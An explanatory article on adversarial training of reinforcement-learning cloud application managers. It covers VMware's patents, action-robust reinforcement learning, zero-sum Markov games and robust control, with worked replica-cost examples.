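# Adversarial training of automated application managers

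## How an automated application manager learns to run software

An automated application manager is a program that runs other programs. A large online service usually consists of many identical copies of a program, called replicas, spread over many machines. The manager chooses how many replicas to run, assigns each one to a machine, distributes incoming requests among them, and allocates processors and memory. It adjusts these choices as demand changes. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) notes that these choices determine the system's cost, speed and reliability.

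Production systems make most of these choices with hand-tuned rules. A typical example is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running replicated services. The HPA compares a utilisation reading, such as processor load, with a threshold and changes the number of replicas accordingly. Rules like this are reliable and need little computation, but they react only to the present reading, and engineers retune them for each deployment. The main proposed alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and shifts over time towards actions that score well. After more than a decade of research, learned managers are still not used in production at scale.

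Automated application managers may fail in conditions that were absent from their training, such as late measurements, sudden surges or broken machines. Adversarial training is meant to prevent such failures. While the manager learns, an adversary (a second learning agent or a fixed rule) disturbs its actions, measurements or workload to lower its score. In 2019 the software company VMware applied for a patent on a simple version, *Adversarial automated reinforcement-learning-based application-manager training*, in which the manager itself occasionally issues a bad action. It is still unclear whether a manager trained this way can also handle trouble that no adversary produced in training. Few experiments on application managers test this directly, so much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, games and networks.

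### Observations, actions and rewards

VMware's patent belongs to a family of patent applications that share a long description of the manager. *Automated reinforcement-learning-based application manager that uses local agents* (Nag, Yankov and colleagues, 2020) gives this description in full. There, the manager is a controller for application programs and the computing environment around them. The environment is everything outside the manager: the applications, the machines they run on, and usually the machine the manager runs on.

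The manager and its environment interact in a loop. The manager issues an action, and the environment carries it out, moves to a new state, and returns an observation and a reward. The manager then updates its policy and issues the next action.

An observation is a list of numbers from log files, operating systems, the virtualisation layer and the applications. It might include the memory allocated to each replica, network delays, the number of current users and the hourly cost of rented machines. An action is also a list of numbers, which encode the operation, the type of target and some arguments. The environment translates this list into a system command, such as adding a virtual server. The learning algorithm starts with no information about what any of these numbers mean, and learns from the rewards which readings matter and which commands help.

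Designs differ widely in what they let the manager change. For plain scaling, Khilji and colleagues give the smallest useful set of actions: remove a replica, do nothing, or add a replica. *SAIR* (2026) describes a manager for machine-learning services that changes replica counts, processor and memory shares, and the rate at which each stage may use graphics processors. The controller in *Learning to Remember* (2026) adjusts the HPA's utilisation target and the limit on incoming requests rather than setting the replica count itself, so Kubernetes' own fail-safes can still protect the running service from a bad decision.

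An observation also doesn't show the full state of the environment. According to Khilji and colleagues, the readings used for scaling decisions arrive seconds to minutes late, and no set of metrics captures everything that affects performance. The manager that Nag and colleagues describe therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state the environment might be in, and updates it after every observation.

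The reward comes from the environment, and the manager cannot alter how the environment computes it. People have to decide what it should measure, which is difficult. The *SAIR* paper warns that a reward based on a simple threshold produces managers that add capacity only after service has fallen below the level promised to customers. Another VMware patent application, *Automated Reinforcement-learning-based Application Manager That Learns And Improves A Reward Function*, describes a method for inferring the reward from human operators. The manager proposes actions, and the operators accept, reject or replace them. An optimisation procedure then searches for metric weights that score the operators' recorded runs higher than runs under random policies.

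The standard formal model for all this is the Markov decision process. Garí, Monge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud*, a survey of 21 articles, define it by five items:

- the set $S$ of states the environment can be in;
- the set $A$ of actions;
- the transition probabilities $P_a(s,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
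- the reward $R_a(s,s')$ for that step;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the manager picks an action from what it observes. The aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

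Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten intervals later counts about 35% as much. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ of a state $s$ is the expected discounted return from that state under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the manager first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

Nobody hands the manager these values, so it estimates them from experience. After each step, one version of the manager in the VMware description corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate:

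$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the manager's previous estimate. When a state keeps leading to bad outcomes, its value falls, and over repeated visits the values of the states that lead into it fall too.

### A running example

Suppose each replica serves 100 requests a second and costs 1 per interval. Every 100 requests a second that go unserved cost 3. The reward is the negative of the total cost. The load is either 200 requests a second or, in a surge, 400. The manager must choose between two and four replicas before it knows the load.

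| Replicas | Cost at load 200 | Cost at load 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The cost of 8 is 2 for the replicas plus 6 for the 200 requests a second they fail to serve. If a surge comes with probability $p$, two replicas cost $2(1-p)+8p=2+6p$ on average and four replicas always cost 4, so two cost less on average when $p$ is below 1/3.

Discounting does not change that threshold if each interval's load is independent of the last. With $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always running two replicas has an expected return of −26, against −40 for always running four. A manager trained under those conditions should settle on two, the better choice there. But if surges later occur in half of all intervals, running two has an expected reward of −5 per interval, against −4 for running four, and the training rewards did not indicate this.

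This example is simplified to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. In real services, replicas take time to start, backlog from one interval carries over into the next, and the load takes many more than two values.

### Exploration and the states that training misses

A manager that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose it tries two replicas once, during a surge, and receives a penalty of 8, then tries four and receives a penalty of 4. Four replicas now have the higher estimated value, and if the manager never tries two again, it won't learn that two replicas usually result in a penalty of 2.

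The usual way to make a manager explore is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the manager takes the action that currently looks best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random from all the actions. Nag and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or 0.01. The rule is old but still in use. *SAIR*, whose manager gets its decisions from a language model, forces epsilon-greedy exploration because such models can explore poorly without it.

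Random exploration is slow, though, and slowest for rare events. In the running example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, half of the random picks match the action the manager would have taken anyway, so it tries the other one in 5% of intervals. If surges occur in 5% of intervals, a manager that otherwise runs two replicas will try four during a surge about once in 400 intervals, or once in 4,000 with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

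That example has only two actions and two loads. Nag and colleagues consider a case with 10,000 states and 1,000 actions, or ten million combinations, and estimate that a manager would need many months to try each one once. If the policy also takes the previous state into account, there are $10^{11}$ combinations, and trying them all would take many thousands of years. In practice, the manager fits a function with a limited number of adjustable parameters, often a neural network, instead of storing a value for every state-action pair. It uses this function to estimate values for pairs it has never tried, based on the pairs it has tried.

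Operators can hardly let an untrained manager make these mistakes on a live service. In the VMware description, the manager therefore trains first on a simulator, then for a time on a live system, before it is deployed on the target. In *Simulator-training for automated reinforcement-learning-based application-managers*, Nag, Yankov and colleagues (2020) fit the simulator to records of actions and the states before and after them, collected from a system already controlled by a manager. A complete table of what follows each action in each state would be too large, so they use functions that approximate the next state and the reward. For states and actions missing from the records, the simulator's predictions are also guesses.

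The gaps in the records are also systematic. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that logs often come from the rule-based policy that engineers hope to replace. A good policy keeps the system out of trouble, so its logs contain no examples of trouble. For example, if a cautious rule always runs four replicas, its logs show calm intervals and surges, all at a cost of 4 and with no unserved requests. A manager that learns only from these logs has no data on what two replicas would cost in a surge. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026), which covers a manager of processor power, states that training from a fixed dataset cannot evaluate a state-action pair that the dataset lacks.

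Another VMware patent application, *Transferable training for automated reinforcement-learning-based application-managers*, describes how a manager trained this way can fail. Good control keeps the system in a region of high-value states, and conventional training visits only a small part of the possible states. Eventually the live system reaches a state that training never covered. The manager then picks an action at random or extrapolates from other states, and a bad choice can move the system into a region about which the manager knows even less. The manager may need many steps to recover, and in the worst case it never does. According to the application, longer training or more simulators would not easily solve the problem.

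This argument is based on diagrams rather than measurements, but work outside application management supports parts of it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, shows how errors accumulate when a policy imitates logged behaviour. At each of $H$ steps, the policy may leave the familiar states, and once it has, it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run, so the total error can grow with $H^2$. According to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), the problem gets worse when a single policy generated the data, because the learner then strays more easily from the narrow range it has seen.

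Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Amidar, a video game in which the player scores by tracing line segments in a maze. They then started a trained agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in. They had not chosen the change to do harm, and it put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet the agent's score fell by a factor of about ten. The size of the drop does not carry over to cloud managers, which read metrics rather than pixels and do a very different task. But the result shows that a learned policy can badly handle a state that looks ordinary to an observer.

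Epsilon-greedy exploration helps little here, because the states in question are often several bad steps away from normal operation. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the manager picks three random actions in a row about once in a thousand tries, and those actions may not lead to such a state.

### Robustness, generalisation and four levels of unseen conditions

A manager should have both robustness and generalisation, which are easy to confuse. Robustness is how well it performs under disturbance, whether or not the disturbance occurred in training. Generalisation is how well it performs outside its training conditions, with or without a disturbance.

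In its classical form, robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst case. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;P)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a chosen set of ways in which the environment might behave and $\inf$ picks out the worst of them. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the two loads of the running example, the answer is four replicas whatever the value of $p$, since a worst case of 4 beats a worst case of 8. The guarantee covers $\mathcal{P}$ and nothing else. At a load of 600, four replicas cost 10.

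A common measure of generalisation is the average return in the training conditions minus the average return in the test conditions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this gap but cautions against relying on it, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A policy that always runs four replicas also has a gap of zero if it trains at a load of 200 and is tested at 400. Its cost is 4 both times, which is twice what it needs to be in calm conditions. The survey recommends looking first at test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

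How much a good test result is worth depends on how far the test lies from training. Four levels of unseen conditions make that distance explicit:

1. A new draw of a trained perturbation. The manager has trained on surges to 400 at random times, and the test has surges to 400 at other random times.
2. The same kind of perturbation beyond the trained range. The surge reaches 600.
3. A new kind of perturbation, or a newly trained adversary. The loads are familiar, but readings arrive late or a machine fails. Or a fresh opponent, trained against the finished manager, chooses when the surges come.
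4. Live deployment. Real users and real machines replace the simulator.

The first two levels follow the distinction in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) between interpolation, where the test environments resemble those of training, and extrapolation, where they fall outside the training range. A single test can mix the two because, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, an environment with several adjustable features may stay within the trained limits on one and exceed them on another. Such a test, for example one where a surge of ordinary height lasts far longer than any in training, belongs to level 2.

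Level 3 is separate because success against one kind of disturbance may predict little about success against another. Chen and colleagues tested robust learning methods under 273 configurations of disturbance, largely on robot and control tasks. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. The robust methods beat ordinary ones on average, though both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew stronger. A newly trained adversary belongs at this level even if it is limited to the same actions as the old one, since it can look for weaknesses that the old one never found.

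At level 4 nobody controls what changes. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the gap between simulation and reality as a policy's score in the simulator minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. They trace the gap to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. They borrow this scheme from robotics for agents built on large AI models, but it also fits an application manager fairly well. Real readings arrive late, and a command to add a replica can take effect late or fail. Other programs on the same machine slow the service down in ways that, as Khilji and colleagues point out, simulators tend to omit. The figure of 3 for every 100 unserved requests may also be a poor estimate of what those requests were worth. Several of these problems can occur in the same minute, or none for weeks, so a quiet month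 after deployment can be an easier test than a well-aimed attack at level 3.

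## Training a manager on its own bad actions

VMware addresses the shortage of bad states in training by having the manager cause them. The company filed the patent application *Adversarial automated reinforcement-learning-based application-manager training* on 22 July 2019. According to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Dev Nag*, VMware filed at least three other applications on learned managers by the same five inventors that day, and this one was published as application 2020/0065703 on 27 February 2020. It later became US patent 10,977,579.

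According to the abstract, the manager learns a policy that should control its applications optimally or nearly optimally. During training it mostly follows this policy but sometimes issues "potentially disadvantageous" actions, which force it to explore a much larger part of the state space. VMware asserts that the resulting policy is more robust and complete than one learned from simulators or records of earlier operation. The abstract gives no measurements to support this.

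The abstract mentions only one learned policy, but it does not specify how the manager finds disadvantageous actions, so there could also be a second policy that learns which actions do the most harm. Other researchers do train a second agent for this. In a thesis on robot control, for example, Laux uses a separate adversary to steer the learner into unknown and difficult states.

A manager could also find bad actions without a second policy, because it already estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. It could issue the action with the highest estimate most of the time and the one with the lowest estimate now and then. This differs from epsilon-greedy exploration, which picks its occasional actions at random. It differs even more from the softmax rule, another option in *Transferable training for automated reinforcement-learning-based application-managers*, which VMware filed on the same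 day. Under softmax, the manager picks each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the rule favours good actions. If the estimates are −2 for two replicas and −4 for four, a manager with $\tau=1$ picks four replicas about 12% of the time. Softmax exploration therefore tends to try actions that look nearly as good as the best, while VMware's scheme tends to try bad ones.

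The difference matters most for states that are several bad steps away from normal operation. Suppose the manager has 1,000 possible actions and explores at random in a tenth of its steps. It then randomly picks any particular action about once in 10,000 steps, and a particular sequence of three about once in $10^{12}$ tries. If the manager instead takes its lowest-valued action in a tenth of its steps, it takes three of them in a row about once in 1,000 tries.

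The lowest-valued action under this rule may not be the worst one, because the estimate for an action that the manager has never tried is a guess. The manager may also keep repeating the same bad action and never try the others. It probably needs some random exploration as well.

### From bad actions to robustness

VMware's argument depends on four conditions. Bad actions must bring the manager into new states, and those states must resemble real failures. The manager must then learn to recover from them, and what it learns must also work for failures it did not cause.

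Bad actions plausibly lead to new states. *Transferable training* includes a case in which they lead to better ones, because every path to the best state-action pair passes through a stretch of poor actions. How far the manager strays depends on how often it issues bad actions. At a rate of 0.1, it will often return to normal before the next one. But the abstract requires only that bad actions be rarer than normal ones, so the rate could be 0.4, in which case all three actions would be bad in 6.4% of three-action runs.

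The new states resemble some real failures but not others. At a load of 200 requests a second, a manager that removes one of its two replicas leaves 100 requests a second unserved. A crashed replica has the same effect. A rise in load to 300 also leaves 100 unserved, but the manager then needs a third replica rather than a replacement for the second. The manager's commands can't reproduce some other failures, such as readings that arrive late or another program on the same machine hogging the processor. If the manager can only remove one replica at a time, it also can't reproduce an outage that takes down half the machines at once.

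Even where a bad action and a crash leave the same state, a manager could become very good at undoing its own mistakes and still be slow to notice a crash. In the VMware description, the manager estimates the state of its environment partly from its own recent actions. If it has just removed a replica, that action explains the drop in capacity, but after a crash it has only the readings, which may be late. The people training it could hide the bad command from the part that estimates the state, but the abstract does not mention this.

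A manager can learn to recover only if recovery is possible, and from some regions it may not be. When the manager enters such a region in a simulator, the people running the training can restart the simulator, but the manager then learns to avoid the region without learning a way out.

The manager must also attribute a poor result to the action that caused it. One version in the VMware description learns only the value of each state, so when it deliberately issues a bad action in a good state, the poor result lowers its estimate for that state. Another version learns a value for each pair of state and action, so the poor result lowers only the estimate for that pair. The second version seems much better suited to this kind of training.

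The last step, from problems caused by the manager to other kinds of problems, matters most to an operator, but the abstract contains no evidence for it. The nearest evidence comes from simulated robots.

### Recovery and precaution

Besides recovering from trouble, a manager can prepare for it, for example by running a spare replica. But a manager that encountered plenty of trouble in training does not necessarily prepare for it.

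Suppose the load stays at 200. In each interval, with probability $\alpha$, a bad command pauses one replica for that interval, but the service still pays for it. (From here on, $\alpha$ is the probability of interference, not the learning rate.) As before, each replica costs 1 per interval, and every 100 unserved requests per second cost 3.

| Replicas | Cost without interference | Cost with interference | Average cost |
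|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | $2+3\alpha$ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On average, three replicas cost less than two only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3. Two replicas cost 2.3 at $\alpha=0.1$, where the spare is a waste, and 3.5 at $\alpha=0.5$, where it is worth having.

Two managers that both train at $\alpha=0.5$ and differ only in what they optimise can keep different numbers of replicas. Both see the paused replica thousands of times and learn that it brings the cost to 5. The first evaluates its policy as if there were no interference, so it compares a cost of 2 with a cost of 3 and keeps two replicas, as it would at any $\alpha$. The second includes the interference in its evaluation, so it compares 3.5 with 3 and keeps three.

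Which manager does better depends on the live service. If the bad commands stop after training and replicas hardly ever fail, running two replicas is the better choice, and the other manager costs 1 more than necessary in every interval. If replicas are missing in half of all intervals, the manager with two replicas costs an average of 3.5 per interval, when 3 is possible.

Few services lose a replica a third of the time, but the threshold for keeping a spare depends on the penalty for unserved requests. If the penalty for every 100 unserved requests a second is $c$ instead of 3, the spare is worthwhile when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/c$. At $c=100$, that happens once a replica is missing in just over 1% of intervals.

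In one version in *Transferable training*, the manager moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action it actually selected for the next state $s'$. If $a'$ is sometimes a deliberately bad action, the estimates include the harm from later bad actions, and the manager learns to keep a spare once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3. However, once training ends and the bad actions stop, its estimates are too pessimistic until it relearns them. A manager that used the best action in $s'$ instead, as many learning methods do, would keep two replicas however many bad actions it issued. It is unclear from VMware's abstract which of these two managers it describes.

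### Optimising for interference

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, make the interference part of the objective. In their probabilistic action-robust decision process, an agent with policy $\pi$ chooses an action at each step. With probability $\alpha$, an opponent with policy $\bar\pi$ replaces it with an action of its own. The policy that actually controls the environment is therefore a mixture:

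$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

The agent looks for the policy that does best when the opponent does its worst:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at $\alpha=1$ the opponent makes every choice. In between, $\alpha$ is the adversary's budget.

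The opponent picks from the same actions as the agent, which limits what the objective covers. Tessler and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is also optimal for the worst environment in a certain set. Each environment in that set behaves as normal with weight $1-\alpha$ and as some other policy could have made it behave with weight $\alpha$. The designer only has to choose $\alpha$, not list the masses, loads or failures that might occur. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore cannot handle every kind of worst case. For an application manager, no value of $\alpha$ adds a surge to 600 requests a second unless one of the manager's own commands could cause it.

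*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same model, with an adversary that takes control with probability at most $\rho$. The paper notes that this model is closely related to robust methods that limit the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the mixture above, the opponent can change the probability of any set of actions by at most $\alpha$.

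Because the opponent replaces the agent's action outright, the problem has an unusually simple structure. Under best play on both sides, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_{a}Q(s,a)$$

At each step the agent picks its best action and the opponent picks the worst one. Neither needs to guess what the other will do in that step. The threat of interference affects the agent only through $Q$, which accounts for what the opponent may do later. This also means the agent always has a deterministic optimal policy.

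In the replica example, the spare helps because the manager starts it before the opponent interferes. If the manager chose the number of replicas again in every interval and the opponent replaced that choice entirely, choosing a spare would not help, because the opponent would override it. The manager would then do best with two replicas at any $\alpha$, even with the robust objective.

The formula also shows how close VMware's scheme could come to this one. Suppose a manager issues its lowest-valued action with probability $\alpha$ and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

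$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\max_{b}Q(s',b)+\alpha\min_{b}Q(s',b)\right]$$

When a problem is small enough for a table of values, this manager solves the action-robust problem without a second policy. If it issues the same bad actions but moves its estimate towards $r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$, it explores just as widely but does not optimise for performance under interference.

### The algorithm

Tessler and colleagues first give an exact method for small problems. It starts with some policy for the opponent and finds the agent's best reply. The opponent then switches, in every state, to the action that looks worst for the agent given the current values. The two steps repeat until nothing changes.

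In a softer version, the opponent moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new policy each round. Each round then multiplies the distance to the correct values by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is 0.9 for a full switch ($\eta=1$), so the error bound halves in about seven rounds. With $\eta=0.1$, the factor is 0.99 and halving takes about 69 rounds. The authors expect the slower version to be less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

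For larger problems they adapt DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions in which one neural network (the actor) outputs an action and another (the critic) estimates its value. They add a third network for the opponent. Training goes as follows:

1. With probability $1-\alpha$ the program takes the actor's action, and otherwise the opponent's. It adds some exploration noise, executes the result, and stores the action, the reward and the new state.
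2. It updates the actor towards actions with a higher value and the critic towards the robust target given above. It does this $N$ times on stored experience.
3. It updates the opponent once, towards actions with a lower value, and goes back to the first step.

The proof of convergence does not extend to neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call this version a heuristic.

They also study a variant in which the opponent adds noise to every action instead of occasionally replacing one. The environment then executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $\bar a$ is the opponent's. In this variant, the agent may need to act at random. In the paper's example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and scores the square of the number executed. At $\alpha=0.1$, an agent that always picks 1 lets the opponent pull the result down to 0.8, for a score of 0.64. If the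 agent instead picks −1 or 1 by coin flip, the opponent does not know which way to pull, and the agent averages at least 0.81.

This variant suits settings such as processor shares, which a manager can adjust smoothly. It makes little sense for commands like "add a replica" and "remove a replica", because the two have no useful average.

### Results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested both variants in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tuned the methods on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, and trained every configuration five times from different random starts. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes without an opponent, on robots with masses not used in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with the type of exploration noise that worked best for it.

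With replaced actions, performance was best when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.15, and fell on either side of that range. With added noise, there was no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change the results radically. The chosen settings for the replacement method were $\alpha=0.1$ and ten actor updates for each opponent update.

They then used these settings on other simulated robots without retuning. On most of them, both methods beat the baseline when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones and when there was no disturbance. The random replacements are similar to what the agents had trained on but milder, since a trained opponent tries to pick the worst action.

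The tests with changed masses are more informative because the opponent in training changed only actions, never the robot itself. This puts the tests at level 3, a new kind of perturbation. But the Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose their settings by performance on those same mass tests. A changed mass is also fairly similar to a changed action, since, as the authors point out, a heavier robot is like one that an adversary pushes in the opposite direction. By the same reasoning, a manager trained on "add a replica" commands that failed might cope with replicas that start slowly. No change to its commands resembles a late reading in this way, so these results give little reason to expect that it would cope with late readings.

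The replacement method did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, where the agent must balance a pole. The settings, which were tuned on Hopper, may not have suited this task, or the opponent may have been too strong for the agent to learn it at all. In a related test, the researchers gave the opponent more updates than the agent. In theory this should make no difference for the replacement method, but it made performance worse. They suggest that the agent got too few updates, or that the pair settled too quickly on a poor solution.

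Agents trained with replaced actions beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, so the opponent's interference seems to provide enough exploration by itself. This supports VMware's idea that bad actions are a useful way to explore.

The authors also kept the robust objective but collected the training data without interference from the opponent. Most of the improvement remained with the noise variant but not with the replacement variant, which the authors conclude needs both the robust objective and the opponent's actions. The experiment did not cover the reverse case, a manager that issues bad actions but optimises an ordinary objective, which is one reading of VMware's abstract.

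### Bad actions on a live service

A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without harming anyone, but a manager's bad actions on a live service affect its users. For example, if a manager makes one decision a minute at a load of 200 requests a second and pauses one of its two replicas in a tenth of all intervals, the service fails to serve 864,000 requests a day, or 5% of the total. An operator could run a third replica during training so that users notice nothing, but then the manager never encounters the shortage it is supposed to learn about.

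VMware also holds patents on more cautious approaches. *Safe-operation-constrained reinforcement-learning-based application manager* (Nag, Burk and colleagues, 2021) describes a manager limited to safe operation, and *Administrator-monitored Reinforcement-learning-based Application Manager* (Nag, Yankov and colleagues) describes one that administrators monitor. A constraint strict enough to protect users would also block many of the bad actions that adversarial training relies on. Operators would have to loosen it during training or allow only mild mistakes, which lead to states that are only mildly bad.

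Tessler and colleagues removed the opponent from data collection so that the agent could learn a robust policy without carrying out the bad actions, but this worked only for the noise variant. In the replacement variant, which better matches commands such as adding and removing replicas, the agent needed to experience the interference.

That leaves the simulator as the obvious place for this training, but a simulator fitted to records of well-run operation is least reliable in the states that bad actions lead to. If it makes recovery look easier than it is, the manager will learn a recovery that fails on real machines. A separate copy of the service, fed with recorded traffic, would partly avoid both problems, since real machines would respond to the bad actions and no users would suffer. However, the operator would have to pay for a second system, and training would run at the speed of real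 machines, which is slow for a learner that needs millions of steps.

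## Adding a second agent: the game and the training loop

A manager's own bad actions cannot cause a surge in load, but the designer can add a second learning agent with actions that the manager lacks, such as setting the load. The two agents then play a game in which whatever one gains, the other loses.

### The zero-sum Markov game

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this kind of game in 1953 as "stochastic games". According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), it was the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a Markov game.

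The two-player zero-sum version adds a set $B$ of adversary actions to the Markov decision process. In each interval both players observe the state $s$ and choose actions $a$ and $b$ at the same time. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. The manager receives the reward $r(s,a,b)$ and the adversary receives $-r(s,a,b)$. If the adversary has only one action, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process.

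The score now depends on two policies, $\pi$ for the manager and $\nu$ for the adversary:

$$J(\pi,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

As Littman points out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, there is often no policy that does best against every opponent. The usual solution is to judge each policy by the opponent that makes it look worst, and to pick the policy that looks best on that measure:

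$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

In the running example, the adversary sets the load to 200 or 400. The minimax policy is to run four replicas, which has a guaranteed cost of 4 per interval. If the manager ran two, the adversary would set the load to 400 and the cost would be 8.

The result is the same if the adversary has to commit first. The manager would run two replicas against a constant load of 200, at a cost of 2, and four against a constant load of 400, at a cost of 4, so the adversary chooses 400. Four replicas and a constant surge are therefore an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own.

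The guarantee can raise the average cost, because real load is not chosen to maximize it. If surges occur in 10% of intervals, two replicas cost 2.6 per interval on average, which is 1.4 less than four replicas. For any surge probability $p$ below one third, four replicas cost $2-6p$ more than two on average. An operator with good records of past load may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the extra 1.4, while an operator of a new service has less reason to trust any estimate of $p$.

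The answer also depends on the adversary's budget. If the adversary could cause a surge with a probability of at most 10% in each interval, the minimax policy would be to run two replicas, at a cost of 2.6.

### When the order of play matters

Neither player needs to act at random in this example, but in other games predictability is costly. Suppose a service runs in two data centres, and the manager has one spare replica to place in either. The adversary sends an extra 100 requests a second to one of the two. If the spare is there, it serves them. If not, they go unserved, at a cost of 3. (The spare itself costs the same in both places.)

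If the manager always puts the spare in the same place, the adversary attacks the other one, and the manager loses 3 every time. If the adversary always attacks the same place, the manager puts the spare there and loses nothing. So with predictable policies, max-min and min-max give different answers, because whoever commits first does worse. If both may choose by coin flip, the manager's average loss is 1.5 in either order.

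Shapley proved that this works in general. In the form that Farina (2024) gives in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, the theorem states that

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu)=\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\nu)$$

for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, as long as the players may randomise. Neither player needs a memory of past intervals, since policies that depend only on the current state are enough. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) covers equilibria in games with continuous states, under continuity conditions.

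The proof also contains a method for solving small games. It starts with any estimate of the value of each state and repeatedly applies

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{\nu(\cdot\mid s)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,b)+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

This requires using a linear program, rather than taking a simple maximum, to solve a table of payoffs at each state like the one for the two data centres. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Littman turned the rule into a learning algorithm, minimax-Q, which estimates a value for each combination of state, agent's action and opponent's action.

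He tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game on a grid of 20 squares, where a defender can block any predictable attacker indefinitely. He also trained players with Q-learning, the standard single-agent method, which looks for deterministic policies. He then froze each trained player and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning players won none of their games against the challengers. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5%. A perfect minimax policy should win half, which suggests that a million steps of training were not enough even on a board this small.

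Whether the manager needs to randomise depends on what the adversary observes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces this to a single design choice, whether the adversary's network receives the other agent's current action as an input. If the adversary sees where the spare replica is before it attacks, the manager loses 3 whether or not it randomises. In such a game, a deterministic policy does as well as any other.

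### The origins in robust control

Engineers treated uncertainty as an opponent long before anyone trained neural networks this way. *H-infinity control*, a branch of control theory, designs controllers that keep a system's errors small relative to the disturbances acting on it. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the design problem as a game:

$$\min_{u}\ \max_{w}\int_0^{\infty}\left(\lVert z(t)\rVert^2-g^2\,\lVert w(t)\rVert^2\right)dt$$

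Here $u$ is the controller's input, $w$ is the disturbance and $z$ is the resulting error. The norms measure total size over time. The term with $g^2$ penalizes the opponent for the disturbance it uses, so the opponent gains only if it causes errors more than $g$ times as large as the disturbance. A smaller $g$ means a more robust controller, but below some level the problem has no solution.

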